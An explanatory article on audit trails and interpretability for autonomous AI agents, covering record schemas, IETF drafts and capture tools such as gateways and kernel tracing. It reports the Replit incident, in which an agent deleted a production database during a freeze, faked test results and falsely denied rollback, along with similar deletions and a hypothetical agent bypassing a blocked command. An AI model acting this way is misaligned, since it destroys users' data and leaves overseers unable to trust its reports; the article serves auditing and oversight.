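# Interpretability and audit trails for autonomous AI decisions in engineering systems

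## What makes an agent's decision inspectable

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps and without a person approving each one. Agents now change software, networks, robots and industrial plant. When an agent changes something it should not have, someone has to work out what it did and why, what information it used, and on whose authority it acted. An audit trail helps by recording the agent's actions in order, in a form that someone other than the operator can check. Interpretability research helps by studying how a model arrives at its output. Both predate agents and are harder to apply to them. Administrators kept audit trails for human users, and researchers developed most interpretability methods for models that make one prediction at a time.

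### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the reasoning engine inside a larger program that also handles perception, memory and tools. That program runs in a loop. It assembles a context (the user's instruction, descriptions of the available tools and whatever has happened so far) and sends it to the model. The model returns text that either ends the work or contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, query a database or change a setpoint. The program executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. A run is one complete execution of the loop, from instruction to end state, and its trace is the step-by-step data recorded during the run.

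In symbols, let c_t be the context at step t. The model assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program draws one:

a_t ~ p(a | c_t)

The context then expands to include the result r_t, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, r_t). At step t, the model can use only c_t and what training left in its weights.

Nobody could audit an agent word by word, even though each word the model generates is in a sense a choice among alternatives. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the model's internal states and takes as its unit the actions to which a policy could apply: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar list and adds that harm usually comes from a sequence of actions. For example, the same deletion command can be routine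 in a test environment and disastrous in a live one, so an auditor can tell little from the command without knowing where it ran and what steps led to it.

A decision is the choice of one action on one pass through the loop, given the context at that pass. This definition misses ordinary replies to the user, which neither list includes. A false reply changes nothing in the engineering system until a person acts on it. The definition also misses omissions, since an agent that fails to check the documentation makes no tool call to record.

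### Four concepts that people confuse

Observability is the degree to which operators can see what a running system is doing, through tools such as dashboards and traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the usual tools assume a single party produces the data, reads them, and could alter them. This assumption is acceptable when everyone involved wants to find the bug.

A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to judge compliance and responsibility afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability, which is the ability to reach that judgment, and from auditing, which is the work of reaching it. A system with excellent dashboards that discard their data after a week is observable but hard to audit.

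Zhu and colleagues describe interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model. A few models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. Large language models are too complex for this, so researchers use after-the-fact methods that probe the model from outside or examine its internal activity.

An explanation is an account of a decision given to a person. It may come from an engineer, an analysis tool or the agent itself, and it may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. Agents' explanations of their own behaviour are often not fully faithful.

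Researchers disagree about how much interpretability an audit needs. Nian and colleagues considered making it a separate requirement but decided that a sufficiently detailed record of each action largely covers it. Zhu and colleagues argue that hidden reasoning itself undermines auditability, and want designers to build interpretability in from the start. Nian and colleagues seem to be right about a rule such as "no deletion without prior approval", because the command and the missing approval are enough to show that the agent broke it, whatever happened inside the model. Their argument concerns rules of this kind, which a machine can check against a record. It is weaker when a rule refers to purpose ("delete customer data only to fulfil a customer's request"), or when an auditor needs to know whether the agent will do the same thing again next week.

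### The engineer's question and the auditor's

An engineer who opens a trace after a failure wants to know which step to fix, and what change to the instructions, tools, permissions or model would have made the run succeed. Rough evidence is enough because the engineer usually knows the system and can try again, and a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

An auditor may be a compliance officer, a regulator or the opposing side's expert in a lawsuit. Auditors ask what happened, whether it complied with the rules in force, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Nian and colleagues add the context of the action to these four questions and turn them into five conditions that a record must meet. Responsibility seldom rests with one party, because a user may instruct an agent, which loads a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service, and a person may approve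 a step along the way.

An example from the same paper shows how much the two readers' needs differ. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote the text, and that a person approved the second attempt. An engineer might not be concerned, since the loop is designed to retry after errors. The auditor needs the missing steps to tell whether the agent did its job or got around a control. In other cases, an auditor can close the case after finding a valid approval, while the engineer still doesn't know why the model put confidential material in the email.

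### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build and host applications by telling an agent what they want, which its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it on X. According to TechTarget, the posts began on 13 July, the fourth day of the experiment. On 17 July Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data and reports and misreporting the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. The next day Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live data.

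The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared, when nothing on the production system was supposed to change. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported for Fortune that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

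The agent's account changed during the conversation. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that early on, the agent wrote that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since the last login. It later wrote that it had run a command, `npm run db:push`, without permission because it "panicked". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked outright whether it had deleted the database, the agent answered yes and listed the instructions it had violated. At Lemkin's request, it also rated the severity of the event at 95 out of 100. It was just as definite that rollback would not work and that all versions of the database were gone.

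Some of this has been corroborated. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. His confirmation is much better evidence than the agent's admission because Replit ran the platform and could look at its data.

The statement about rollback was false. Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes as something a rollback reverses. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the false statement delayed recovery. Lemkin called it a lie. SaaStr also attributes it to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would explain why the agent didn't know a rollback would work, but hardly why it denied this so confidently.

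The agent's confession, as Nolan and SaaStr report it, doesn't clearly explain how the data were lost. In it, the agent saw database queries come back empty, panicked, and then ran the destructive command. If the database was already empty, that command did not empty it. The queries may have failed for some other reason while the data were still there, or an earlier action may have already removed the data. A timestamped list of queries and commands would probably settle the order, but none appears in the published accounts. The command's name isn't enough to show what it did, because `npm run` executes whatever script the project's configuration file defines under that name, and the agent had been editing the project for days.

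The published evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots of the chat. The Stack noted that he had not released the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Register, one of five press reports on the case collected by the AI Incident Database, attributes the account of the deletion to Lemkin, and the Incident Database's own summary uses "reportedly" throughout. Replit's platform did keep checkpoints, which are project snapshots that a user can restore. These show the state before and after a change but don't identify the call that made it. According to the guide that The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverted the agent's conversation context along with the project's database, so repairing the damage could remove part of the evidence from the working project. More recent Replit documentation describes rolling forward again to a later checkpoint, which would ease this problem.

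An engineer could act on all this without resolving the contradictions. Replit had used one database for both development and live data, and SaaStr says the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from reaching the live records. Masad announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The confession, as the press quoted it, concerns the agent's bad judgment, but the main repair was to remove its access to the live data.

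An auditor would have made less progress. It seems clear enough that the agent broke the freeze. Responsibility is harder to assign because the platform's design, the agent's behaviour and the customer's assumptions all contributed, and SaaStr concedes that it never imagined the preview and live versions sharing a database. The evidence is also hard to trust, since one party to the dispute held the screenshots and the other held the servers. Lemkin later told Nolan that the mistake was relying on what the agent said about the deletion instead of challenging it. SaaStr lists an audit trail of every AI decision, code change and deployment among the things the industry lacks.

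The case was not isolated. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, for ABC) reported that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the production database of PocketOS, a software supplier to car rental firms, in about nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. At that speed nobody is going to intervene partway through, so the investigation depends on what the system recorded as it acted.

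### Why ordinary software logs fall short

Engineers have long debugged software from its logs, which works because the program is fixed. A log line only needs to record that a function ran with a certain input, because the source code shows what the function does with that input. Running the function again usually reproduces the fault.

An agent breaks this arrangement when it draws an action from p(a | c_t). The same context can yield a harmless query on one run and a destructive command on the next, and no line of source code marks where the runs diverge. Replaying the run is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a context leads to the destructive command once in 200 draws on average. An engineer who replays that step 50 times has a 78% chance (0.995 to the power of 50) of never seeing the failure, and might conclude that the agent is sound. Engineers can establish what the agent did in the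 original run only from a record made at the time.

The second difficulty is the agent's growing context. In conventional code, the cause of a bad call is usually nearby, in the arguments or in the function that made the call. An agent at step 40 has the results of 39 earlier steps in front of it, and any of them may have influenced its choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a malicious instruction, hidden in a document the agent retrieves, that passes through several rounds of reasoning before it triggers a harmful tool call. By then the log shows a well-formed request from an authorised agent, and the document appears many entries earlier as a routine retrieval. More generally, Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator has to infer the dependencies. Unintentional errors spread in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues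 warn that a small one early in a plan can cascade through the tasks that depend on it.

Text can also drop out of the context, because agent software commonly shortens or summarises older material once a conversation outgrows what the model can take in. Lemkin's project had run for more than 100 hours, and the published accounts do not establish whether the eleven warnings were still in the context when the agent ran its command. If they had dropped out, the engineer should fix how the software manages context. If all eleven were still there and the agent ran the command anyway, written instructions cannot serve as a safety control on that platform, even with better context management.

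## What a record of a decision must contain

A copy of the Replit agent's context would have shown whether it still contained the eleven warnings, but someone has to decide to keep one before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues decide what to keep by starting from the verdict an audit should reach and working back to the evidence that verdict requires.

### The verdict and its five parts

They write the verdict as a list of five items:

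V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, and c is the situation in which the agent took it, including earlier attempts and approvals. This c is broader than c_t, the text the model receives at each step. The finding ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. Each item depends on a different property of the record, and Nian and colleagues call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

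| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | Action coverage rate; record fidelity |
| c, the situation | Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage; gap burden |
| ν, the finding | Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate; audit detection latency |
| r, the responsible parties | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness; attribution chain depth |
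| σ, the protection | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength; verification cost |

The two metrics for actions separate missing entries from thin ones:

Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity = the average, over the actions in the record, of (needed fields present ÷ needed fields)

The needed fields are the smallest set of observable facts from which someone could reconstruct an action's effect outside the agent. If an agent makes 20 database calls, the needed fields for each might be the tool name, the arguments, the result and the caller. A log that lists only the tool name for each call has perfect coverage, because it includes all 20 calls, but a fidelity of 0.25, because it records one of the four needed fields. An auditor can't tell from this log what any of the calls did.

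An auditor can measure how much of the situation a record captures by dividing the run into phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as a retry or a wait for approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total size of the missing phases, in steps or in time. Both measures are necessary because a record that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

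The decidability rate is the share of policies for which an auditor can tell from the record whether they were followed. Detection latency is the time between a violation and when the record is sufficient to establish it. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the record contains the whole chain of responsibility, from the component that acted back to the person or system that started the work. Chain depth is the average number of links recovered per action. If a user instructs an agent, the agent calls an add-on, the add-on calls an outside service, and the log names only the service, then completeness is zero and depth is one.

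An operator or auditor who has only the log can't calculate the coverage rate or attribution completeness, because the first requires the number of actions the agent actually took and the second requires the true chain to compare with the record. An experimenter who planted the actions can calculate both, and so can an auditor with a second, independent record.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of the metrics meet thresholds that each deployment sets. This definition excludes detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, which indicate how burdensome an audit would be. They offer no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so an operator who sets them low enough can call almost anything auditable. They also set the decidability rate to 1 when there are no policies to check, so an operator that never writes down its rules gets a perfect score on that metric.

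### When a rule cannot be decided

Policy checkability covers only machine-checkable rules, called structural policies. Checking a record against a structural policy can return "comply", "violate", or ⊥, which means that the record is not sufficient to determine which. The paper's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which ⊥ is unavoidable.

Checking whether a policy was followed requires certain fields from the records of the steps that could help settle the question. For an approval rule, these steps include the approval as well as the action. If such steps exist but a required field is missing from all of their records, an auditor cannot determine whether the policy was followed.

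The proof takes two lines. Write R(s) for the fields about step s that an auditor can recover. To decide π, the auditor needs every field in F(π) from somewhere, so the records of the relevant steps must between them contain the whole set:

F(π) ⊆ the union of R(s) over all s in S(π)

A field that is missing from each R(s) is also missing from their union, so the condition fails.

This is nearly true by definition, and Nian and colleagues say it is not a deep result. It matters because software gives every record of a given type the same fields. If a designer leaves out the approver's identity, it is missing from every record, and no amount of other data will show whether an approval rule was followed. Adding the field later does not restore the missing information for earlier runs.

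The proposition takes F(π) as given, but choosing that set requires judgment. Suppose a gateway lets a command through only after checking for an approval, and logs "approval found". Some auditors would accept this entry in place of the approval itself. Others would want to see the approval, particularly if they were investigating the gateway.

### One deletion in eight fields

Bindschaedler and colleagues turn these general requirements into a specific format. Their Agent Flight Recorder writes one structured event for each action, with eight fields that include what the model proposed and who requested the action.

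A monitoring agent at an online shop detects that storage is nearly full and asks an operations agent to free some space. The operations agent retrieves the runbook, the written procedure for the job. The runbook lists a disk volume, vol-7, as left over from an old migration. The agent proposes to delete it, the engineer on call approves, and the deletion succeeds. However, another team had moved the live orders database onto vol-7 after the runbook was last revised.

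| Field | What it holds | Entry for this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | delete_volume, target vol-7 |
| Policy evaluation | The checks on the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Destructive-command rule, version 4: escalate to a person, 02:09:40 |
| Human approval | The approver, the prompt on their screen and the time | On-call engineer, account ops-3; "Delete volume vol-7?"; 02:14:09 |
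| Execution | The exact command and parameters sent to the tool | delete_volume, target vol-7, force = true, 02:14:11 |
| Effects | The return value, change of state or error | Success; vol-7 no longer exists; 800 GB free |
| Context provenance | Documents with their digests, earlier tool outputs, and the environment | Storage runbook, March revision, with digest; disk usage report; production |
| Code provenance | Digests of the agent program, tool code and add-ons | Agent version 2.8; storage tool version 1.3; one digest for each |
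| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, its own record of the request, and the authority it passed on | Monitoring agent; digest of its event; "free space on the orders cluster" |

A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Here it lets the auditor confirm which revision of the runbook the agent retrieved, even if someone has corrected the document since.

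The intent and execution entries differ by the words "force = true". The model proposed an ordinary deletion, which the storage system would have blocked because the volume was in use. The tool's own code added the option that skips this check. With the execution field alone, an engineer would probably conclude that the model had proposed a forced deletion, and would rewrite its instructions. The approval field includes the prompt, which showed the engineer on call the name of a volume and nothing about orders. The shop found three things to repair (the runbook, the tool and the prompt) without knowing anything about the model's internal activity.

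Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's written reasoning out of the schema, a choice that others dispute. They also recommend that the approval field in a production system contain a cryptographic signature or token tying the approver to the action. Without one, any program that can write to the log can put a name in that field. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would add the specific policy clauses behind each decision. In the example, these clauses would show why the rule escalated the command instead of blocking it.

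Separate fields also make events easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and then searched for them. A text search of ordinary logs for safety checks returned 79 matches, one of them correct, and a search for delegations returned 13, again with one correct. Lookups by field returned only the correct events. The team wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared field lookups with plain text search, so the advantage over a good commercial log tool is probably smaller.

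The code provenance field identifies the version of the agent that ran, but not who decided that this version was fit for production. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a separate trail for such decisions. It covers the model from training data to deployment and records approvals, waivers and attestations as separate entries instead of leaving them in emails. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which model version and prompt templates were live that day and who had approved them. A record of the chatbot's individual actions would not contain the approvals. If the two trails share version identifiers, an auditor can trace the deletion of vol-7 to the person who released version 2.8.

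### The same record without the approval

The shop requires approval before a destructive command runs. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know what the command was, when it ran, who approved it and when they approved it. A record with all eight fields shows that the deletion complied, since the engineer approved it two seconds before it ran.

Without the human approval field, the auditor can still see from the other seven that the rule escalated the proposal at 02:09:40 and that the command ran at 02:14:11. But the auditor cannot tell whether the engineer approved the command in between, or nobody answered and the software let it through when the request timed out. The shop broke its rule only in the second case, so the verdict has to be ⊥. More detail about the runbook, the disk or the agent's code would not change this.

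*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Auditable Agents* by some of the same researchers, proves this point in general. If a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, and both histories leave the same records, then any procedure that uses only those records and never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

Designers should make the approval field compulsory, with an explicit value such as "none" for commands that nobody approved. An auditor can then treat "none" as evidence of a violation. If the recorder writes the field only when there is an approval to record, a missing field could mean either that nobody approved the command or that the approval wasn't recorded.

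Zhao and colleagues draw a similar contrast in a case they invented for teaching. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the policy requires a person to first approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. An authorisation server, separate from the agent, issues the grants. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. The grant may well have existed, so it would be wrong to call this a violation. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping fault.

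The firm's policy is also stricter than the shop's because it ties approval to the details of the action. The shop's engineer approved the deletion of vol-7 but never saw the force option. The shop complied with its rule as written, but if the rule had required approval of the exact command, the same record would show a violation. Even then, as Zhao and colleagues note, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood.

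### A draft format at the IETF

Several people have submitted proposals for recording what agents do to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed about the contents of a record. It is an individual draft, posted without the backing of an IETF working group, and has no IETF endorsement. The IETF's page for the March version lists no document stream and no responsible director. The "Standards Track" label in the heading is the status Sharif wants for the document. The August version expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

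That version has twelve mandatory fields: an identifier for the record, a timestamp, the agent's identity, its version, the session, the type of action, its details, its outcome, a trust level (how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity), two links to the previous record, and the phase (whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action). The phase field is new since March. Sharif added it because a log written after the action can satisfy every other requirement without giving evidence that a check stopped or permitted the action beforehand.

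The draft's mandatory fields record less about the deletion than the Flight Recorder's eight. For a tool call, the record must include the tool's name and a digest of its parameters, but it must leave out raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy. If the tool is called delete_volume, an auditor can still tell that the command was destructive. But many operations agents work through a general command line, where the entries for a harmless listing and a forced deletion would differ mainly in an unreadable digest. An auditor can check for a particular command by calculating its digest and comparing the two. Otherwise, the auditor has to get the original parameters from a separate store, which the draft permits but does not require.

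A trail can also conform fully to the draft without showing whether the shop's approval rule was followed. The draft has an optional field for a person who intervenes in or overrides the agent's action, and a record type for referring a decision to a person. A record of that type must name the person or system that receives the request, but no mandatory field holds the answer. Sharif keeps the mandatory list short so that developers can adopt the format gradually, but a deployment could make the optional fields compulsory.

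A different proposal has got further. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions, and an IETF working group has adopted their draft as a basis for its own work. This makes it a working-group document, which is still a draft and binds nobody. The July text sets seven minimum contents for an audit event:

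- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- the assessment of risk behind the decision
- any later withdrawal of access and its cause

This list covers authority better than Sharif's but covers consequences less well, since it omits the action's result. Zhao and colleagues found that the September version also doesn't require a record to include the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A record could therefore omit the force option too. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) posted another draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture*, in September, so developers who want a settled IETF format will have to wait.

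### Retries, blocked attempts and handoffs

Each of these formats describes a single action, but the meaning of an action can depend on earlier attempts. Suppose the shop's guardrail had blocked the deletion outright, and the agent had then issued an equivalent command through a general command line that the guardrail did not cover. A trail of only completed actions would contain one unremarkable command. If the trail also recorded the blocked attempt, it would show that the agent got around a control. In Nian and colleagues' email example, the agent also tried again after a block, but a person approved the second attempt. A reader can distinguish the two cases only from the intermediate records.

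Sharif's draft handles this by treating "denied" and "escalated" as separate outcomes, with optional reason codes. The recorder must write these decisions before anything executes. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent needs a record of its authorisation beforehand, and the draft expects a second record of the result. If only the first record exists, the auditor at least knows that the agent had permission and that something interrupted the action or its recording.

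A missing entry is harder to interpret. If a trail shows no retry, the agent may have succeeded the first time, or nobody may have recorded the failure. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their phase coverage metric does not distinguish these cases by itself. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the question as open.

Handoffs between agents cause a different kind of loss. In another of their examples, agent A passes a task to agent B, which loads a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that B selected the add-on during the run. An investigator who sees only this log will blame B. To prevent this, the Flight Recorder's delegation field contains a digest of the event in A's log where A made the request, so that an auditor can follow the chain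 backwards from one log to the next. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* similarly links each record to the parent agent's, and treats a record that names only the acting party as insufficient. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, Sharif's draft gives each path its own session and requires the parent's delegation record to reference that session.

An agent also passes information to itself when it writes to a memory it will read later or summarises a long conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes records for these transfers too. The records consist mostly of identifiers, digests and labels that point to the full content elsewhere, and include a fixed list of the constraints in force. An auditor can compare this list with the context after a summary to see whether the summary dropped a rule.

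### Whether five dimensions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that a verdict has five parts, that each part needs one dimension, and that any proposed sixth is either already covered or a different sort of thing. Their case that all five are necessary is good, because a complete and detailed log can still fail if someone could have rewritten it, and a perfectly protected log can omit who approved the decision. Their case that five are enough is weaker, because they chose the five parts of the verdict themselves. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness and that robots or agents under real-time safety constraints might need more.

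The number of classes certainly depends on the purpose. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) adapts the framework to judge claims based on safety tests and uses eight classes. It splits policy checkability into the permissions an agent had and the policy in force. It also adds a class for whether an agent behaves differently because it is being tested, which matters a great deal for a test result and much less for the deletion of vol-7.

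Zhao and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They keep the five dimensions but find that three need stricter conditions. Coverage must be based on a record that the agent does not write. An approval must cover an action's arguments whenever the policy requires approval of those arguments. Auditors must also test whether a log is complete separately from whether anyone has altered it. These conditions are stricter because Zhao and colleagues judge claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". One violation refutes this claim, but to support it, an auditor must also rule out emails that never reached the log. An agent's own log can't do that, however well protected it is. The original framework has a metric for coverage, but using it requires the auditor to know what the agent did. These conditions look more like repairs to the five dimensions than a sixth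 dimension.

Nian and colleagues' treatment of interpretability is less convincing. They include it in record fidelity, which they define as a count of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's *effect*. A record can therefore score a perfect 1 without any information about why the model chose the action. This did no harm in the shop's case, because the runbook listed vol-7 and the agent followed it. But if the runbook had listed vol-1 and the agent had still proposed to delete vol-7, the eight fields would show what the agent read and what it proposed but not why, and the engineer would not know what to fix.

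*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers for more in its guidance on auditability, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. The second item is missing in the vol-1 case, and recording it would take more than adding a field. A gateway can observe a command directly, but a person or a tool has to infer a document's influence on a model, and may infer it wrongly. Interpretability therefore seems better treated as a separate requirement, with its own standard of evidence, for any audit that has to explain or predict an agent's behaviour.

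Nian and colleagues classify privacy as a constraint on how to design the evidence. This seems right, because privacy does not help anyone reach a verdict, and a highly intrusive record can support a good one. Privacy can still determine the result. If a privacy rule removes a field from every relevant record and leaves no other way to obtain it, Proposition 1 applies just as it would if a designer had forgotten the field. They mention redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments as possible ways to reconcile privacy with auditing, but they do not establish which would leave a record detailed enough to audit.

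## How records are captured and what they miss

The eight fields in the record of the vol-7 deletion came from different parts of the system, including the model, the tool's code and the storage system. A recorder in only one of these places would have missed some of the fields. Developers can put a recorder in the framework that runs the agent loop, on the connection to the model, at a gateway in front of the tools, or in the operating system.

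| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | How an action could go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework callbacks | Each step of the loop, with arguments, results and retries | What a command does once it starts another program | Some code acts without triggering the callback |
| Model-call middleware | The context sent to the model and the full response | How the program carried out the request | A script that the agent wrote keeps acting without further model calls |
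| Tool gateway | The caller, arguments, policy decision and result of each call | The context behind the call, and anything the tool adds later | The agent reaches the tool by another route |
| Operating-system tracing | Processes, files and network connections on one machine | The purpose of an action, and changes inside remote services | The action runs on a machine without the tracer |

### Callbacks in the framework

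A framework is the library that runs the agent loop, such as LangChain or AutoGen. Many frameworks let developers register callbacks, functions that run at set moments, such as before each tool call. Callbacks are easy to install and can record retries and handoffs as they happen.

Interfaces for reporting events only work if every part of the program uses them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. ZeroClaw has a dedicated interface for reporting events, but 68 files in 19 of its 29 modules bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Its module for human approvals contained only one of the 17 files that dealt with approvals, and it had no modular audit trail of actions. The share of files with scattered logging hardly changed over four versions, while the number of files more than doubled. Yu found these files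 by searching for code patterns, so some of the 68 may contain only debugging messages that no auditor would want. Still, a developer who adds a tool to a framework like this has to remember to report its actions, and the tool will work just as well without that reporting.

### Middleware on calls to the model

Middleware is software that handles the traffic between two programs. It can save the exact context c_t and the response at every step when placed on the connection to the model. The published accounts of the Replit deletion lack this evidence. The middleware receives most tool results one step late, because the program calling the model adds each result to the next context. If the run crashes before the model's next turn, the middleware never receives the result of the last action.

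A recorded request for a tool call doesn't prove that the call ran. In the vol-7 case, the middleware would have recorded a proposal to delete the volume, but not the force option or the engineer's approval. The middleware is more useful alongside another recorder. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes an agent system that checks tool calls through a framework callback and also scans model traffic through a proxy, partly to catch tool requests that bypass the callback. An investigator can search the proxy's log for requests with no matching callback event. In each case, either the call never ran or the callback missed it.

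### A tool gateway

A tool gateway is a component that every tool call is supposed to pass through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on the cluster-management system Kubernetes, puts one between agents and their tool servers, and between agents themselves. The gateway authenticates the agent and the user, sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine, and logs the call with the decision. It can refuse a call, so its log can include blocked attempts.

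Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a working gateway, described in *AEGIS*, and measured the delay and false alarms it causes. Their code patches the libraries that agents use to contact a model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the call to the gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for risky patterns and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent cannot run tools or contact a model. Aegis supports 14 frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go.

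Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. The test ran on a local deployment, and a gateway in another data centre would add network delay. Microsoft reports that its own gateway takes less than a millisecond per call, but this figure covers only policy evaluation.

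Aegis also raised six false alarms on 500 benign calls, a rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an OR condition, which resembles a known attack pattern. If every call carried the same independent risk, an agent making 100 calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.988^100). That chance would probably be higher for an agent that mostly queries databases and lower for one that mostly reads files. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools.

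These results are good evidence that a team can put a recording checkpoint in front of many kinds of agent without slowing them much, but they do not show that the record is complete. Aegis intercepts calls in the patched library, and Yuan and colleagues say it offers no protection when an agent calls a tool or service directly. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the Aegis paper, add that Aegis's records identify the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation.

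The gateway's position also affects what it records. If the shop's gateway stood in front of the storage tool, it would log an ordinary deletion, because the tool added "force = true" after the request had passed through the gateway. To capture that option, the shop would need a recorder between the tool and the storage system.

### Tracing by the operating system

A single tool call can contain many actions. *Aegis OS* (2026), which concerns a different system from the Aegis gateway, analysed 52 production sessions of coding agents. Of their 28,087 tool calls, 11,070 were shell commands, and 39% of those were compound commands or short scripts. A gateway can record the text of a script, but if the script deletes every file older than a week, the text doesn't show which files were deleted.

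The operating system can record an agent's actions because a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. System calls alone show very little about why the agent acted, so *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records them together with the messages between the agent and the model.

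AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets engineers run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One set of probes reads model traffic at the functions that encrypt and decrypt it, and another records system calls. AgentSight then looks for three links between a model response and a system event:

- The event came from the agent's process or one that it started.
- The event followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
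- A file name, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Zheng and colleagues write that these signals definitively establish causation, which seems too strong because two commands running in parallel can fall within the same window and touch the same file. The signals do give an investigator a good list of candidate causes.

The tracer AgentSight slowed Claude Code, a coding agent, by 3.4% when it studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%. The team ran each task only three times with the tracer and three times without it. The largest difference was about four seconds in a two-minute task, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could easily produce. The overhead is probably small, but these tests can't measure it precisely.

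In another trial, six coding agents worked on the same project, and AgentSight recorded 3,153 events even after merging related ones. The events showed agents waiting for each other to release files. A separate framework log for each agent would show the delays but not their common cause.

Operating-system tracing is weakest when the action happens on another machine. If an agent deletes a storage volume at a cloud provider, the local kernel handles only a network connection. A probe could read the request if the program uses an encryption library that the probe covers, but the deletion itself happens on the provider's machines. An agent with administrator rights could probably also turn off the tracer.

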